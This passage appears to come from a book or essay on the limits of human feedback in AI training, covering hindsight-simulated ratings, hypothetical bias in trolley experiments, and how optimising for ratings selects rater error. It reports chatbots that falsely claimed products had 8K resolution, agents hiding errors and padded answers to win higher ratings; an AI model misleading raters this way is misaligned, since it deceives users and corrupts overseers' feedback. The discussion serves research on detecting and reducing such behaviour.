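Some behaviour looks fine at first and goes wrong later. Someone watching a simulated bus drive along a proposed route may not know how thousands of commuters will change their journeys, and a doctor reading a treatment plan may not know how the patient's tumour will respond. In the 2012 drug experiment by Akrour and colleagues, the programmed expert avoided this problem by judging the tumour and the side effects at the end of treatment.

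A rater who answers before seeing the outcome has to predict it, and the agent may be able to influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot can see the features of three products, while the customer knows only what the chatbot says. In one test, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three had it. A chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation claimed that two of them did.

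Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, postpones the rating until the consequences are visible:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy something.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, for example that the new television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
3. The rater sees the outcome and says which of two such episodes was better.
4. Ordinary preference training uses these answers.

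The difference between the two kinds of rating is whose belief about the state of the world, s, determines the expected benefit U:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{rater's belief}}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{simulator's belief}}[U(s)]$$

The chatbot can change the rater's belief by describing a product too favourably, but it cannot influence the simulator if the simulator never sees the conversation. Like decoupled feedback, this keeps the agent's influence out of the judgement.

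Liang and colleagues measured the real benefit to the customer on a scale from −1 to 1. A purchase that lacks the required feature scores −1, and no purchase scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest one costs $800 scores 0.8. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real benefit fell below zero, but both rose when it was trained on hindsight ratings.

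Two hundred people then shopped with the finished chatbots. They rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
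| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell which chatbot had served them better until they knew the outcome. This is strong evidence that ratings given at the end of a conversation can miss how well a chatbot served someone. The study provides less evidence about training on human hindsight, because a language model played the customer, the simulator and the rater during training.

The method also depends on the simulator's accuracy. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors are harmless in one respect, because the chatbot cannot increase them by talking. But the chatbot still influences what people buy, so it can learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator assumes that every television lasts ten years, a fragile one will get good ratings in hindsight. The shop was easy to simulate because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Simulating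 a bus network or a course of treatment takes many more steps, and an error in the model could turn a correct rating into a misleading one, as with the false videos of robots. Liang and colleagues accept that complex processes will need more adaptive simulations.

Ratings made in hindsight can also miss what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. In the human study, people who bought nothing got no further information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a suitable television would not have lost any points in the second rating. To catch such mistakes, the program would have to simulate the rejected options as well.

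### When the rater has no settled view

A rater may see all of a behaviour and know exactly what will follow, and still not know what to think of it. Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the form of the question affects the result. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the second bet. Similarly, a reward model fitted to comparisons might rank two trajectories differently from one fitted to scores, even if the same person gave both.

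Answers about imagined situations can also differ systematically from what people do when the stakes are real, which researchers call *hypothetical bias*. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this with a version of the trolley dilemma. They told 192 students that five mice would get a painful electric shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send the shock to a single mouse in another cage. (No mouse got a shock.) Another 83 students only read about the situation, and 34% of them said they would not press the button. Of the students who faced real mice, only 16% did not press it.

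The students had also judged ten written dilemmas beforehand. Their answers predicted what they said about the imagined mice, but did not significantly predict what they did with the real ones. The answers did predict how much doubt and discomfort the students felt about their real decision.

The evidence that a preference for minimising total harm predicts choices better for imagined mice than for real ones is weaker than it sounds. A stronger preference was associated with 2.14 times the odds of pressing the button for imagined mice and 1.35 times the odds for real ones. Only the first association was statistically significant, but the two did not differ significantly from each other. Calculated from the published figures, the difference is about 0.9 standard errors, and about 2 would be needed for significance. *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical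 Behavior* (Evans and Brandt, 2019) is a commentary that discusses this comparison. The shift from 34% to 16% does not depend on the comparison.

A later experiment, *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), gave 438 people a choice that involved minor but real physical harm. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes a study of this kind in which two volunteers would get a shock unless the participant redirected it to a third. Participants' earlier answers to written dilemmas had only a "very modest" connection with what they did. After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and so many reversed their decision that the first choice did not predict the second.

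When people's imagined and real answers differ, it isn't obvious which a learner should adopt. A student who has 20 seconds to decide in front of a cage of mice may feel the stakes more keenly than someone filling in a form, but may also think less clearly. People in these experiments also acted or predicted their own actions, whereas a rater usually judges what a machine should do. The experiments are good evidence that realism and context can change an answer, but they don't show how far off ratings of imagined machine behaviour are.

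### Asking again, asking why and accepting "I can't tell"

Repeating a question is a cheap way to find unsettled views. Suppose a share s of raters have a settled view and always repeat their answer, while the rest pick one of two options at random each time. The share of matching answers is then

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

If raters choose between the same two behaviours twice and 80% of the answers match, only 60% of the raters have a settled view, assuming the other 40% guess and half of them match by chance. The true share may be even lower, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent. Asking twice also won't reveal a mistake that someone makes both times.

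People may also change their answers on principle. Some participants in the shock experiment reversed their choice because they thought it was unfair for the same people to suffer twice. One explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before". A program that treated the reversal as noise would have missed a preference about fairness over time.

Asking for reasons can uncover such preferences. Others in the experiment said that the pair at least had each other, while the third volunteer was alone. Neither consideration appears in the usual description of a trolley dilemma, so a reward model that counts only the people harmed could not represent either one. A designer who reads these explanations can add the missing features. This is evidence that reasons reveal what people care about, but it doesn't show that giving reasons makes their ratings more accurate, since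 people in the browser-agent studies also had reasons for approving wrong answers.

Raters can also decline to answer. Participants in the second browser-agent study could say that they had insufficient information, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues realised while running the study that this was a valid answer for several tasks. The human judges in Marro and colleagues' experiment could leave an alleged error unresolved, and the program then excluded that episode from the ranking.

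The earlier delivery robot, which can take route A for a sure 5 or gamble on route C, shows how valuable this option can be. Suppose a rater understands 60% of such routes and judges them with 95% accuracy, but has to guess about the rest. Overall, the rater is right 77% of the time, which is too low for the robot to act on, so it does best to take A and get 5. If the rater says "I can't tell" instead of guessing, the robot can trust the remaining answers and take A in the other cases. Its expected result rises to

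$$0.6 \times 6.525 + 0.4 \times 5 \approx 5.9$$

where 6.525 is the expected result with a rater who is right 95% of the time.

This works only if raters know when they are guessing. People often do when a clip is blurred or a question is plainly too hard, but they are less likely to notice when an answer looks right, so the option protects less well against behaviour that misleads them. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, training the model made people more likely to approve a wrong answer with complete confidence. The improved browser-agent interface also raised confidence in wrong answers.

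When a rater can't judge a behaviour, the agent can defer the decision, either by keeping to familiar behaviour or by asking again when the situation arises. Waiting can help because people often form their views during the task. In the first browser-agent study, several participants changed their goal after seeing partial or complete results. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. Asking them before the task would probably not have revealed these preferences, because they didn't yet know there was a choice to make.

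Participants liked the agent asking for clarification, and some wanted it to group several questions into one interruption. The study didn't test whether such questions led to better results. An agent that has to act at once, such as a car in traffic, can't stop to ask, so an uncertain answer given in advance may be the best available.

### Why high ratings select for rater error

All these failures get worse as a program optimises harder for ratings. A rating is the sum of the behaviour's true quality and the rater's error, so selecting for high ratings favours both good behaviour and behaviour that people overrate. Similarly, the estimated-optimal trajectory, which the reward model scores highest, may be one that the model overrates. A rater can correct the reward model's errors, but someone else has to correct the rater's.

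Unfamiliar behaviour is particularly likely to receive the highest ratings. Suppose people rate 50 familiar clips and 50 unfamiliar ones. True quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Rating errors are independent of quality and average 0, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for familiar clips and 2 for unfamiliar ones.

| Highest-rated clip in each group | Average rating | Average true quality | Average error |
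|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The highest-rated clip is an unfamiliar one about 99% of the time. A program that picks it gets a true quality of about 1.0, but it could have got 2.0 by ignoring all the unfamiliar clips. With only one clip of each kind, the unfamiliar one would have the higher rating half the time, and picking it would cause no such loss on average. As the search grows, it increasingly favours the group of clips that people judge least accurately.

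In this example, the chosen clip is still better than average. Optimisation does more harm when the behaviour that impresses raters makes the result worse, as with the agent that hides its errors or the chatbot that promises 8K resolution. The padded answers mentioned earlier are a milder example. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) found that training on reward models consistently makes answers longer. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about Wen and colleagues' experiment, but they accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They add that this has already happened in real products trained on user feedback.

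Asking people to rate behaviour before the agent produces it doesn't remove the selection for misleading behaviour. If a search for the highest predicted reward finds behaviour that both the reward model and the rater overrate, the rating reinforces the model's mistake, and the next search will favour similar behaviour. Such a search can even show raters the most misleading behaviour sooner than ordinary training would.

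One remedy is to trust ratings less where people are less reliable. In the example with 100 clips, the best estimate of a clip's quality is 0.8 times its rating if the clip is familiar and 0.2 times its rating if it is unfamiliar. A program that used these estimates would usually choose the familiar clip with the highest rating. It would choose an unfamiliar clip only if that clip's rating were more than four times as high.

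Finding the right factors requires comparing ordinary ratings with much more careful ones. Lang and colleagues mention the possibility of combining many quick judgements based on a partial view with a few careful ones based on the full record. The careful judgements should cover plenty of unfamiliar behaviour that raters scored highly, because a random sample would contain few of the cases that fooled them most.
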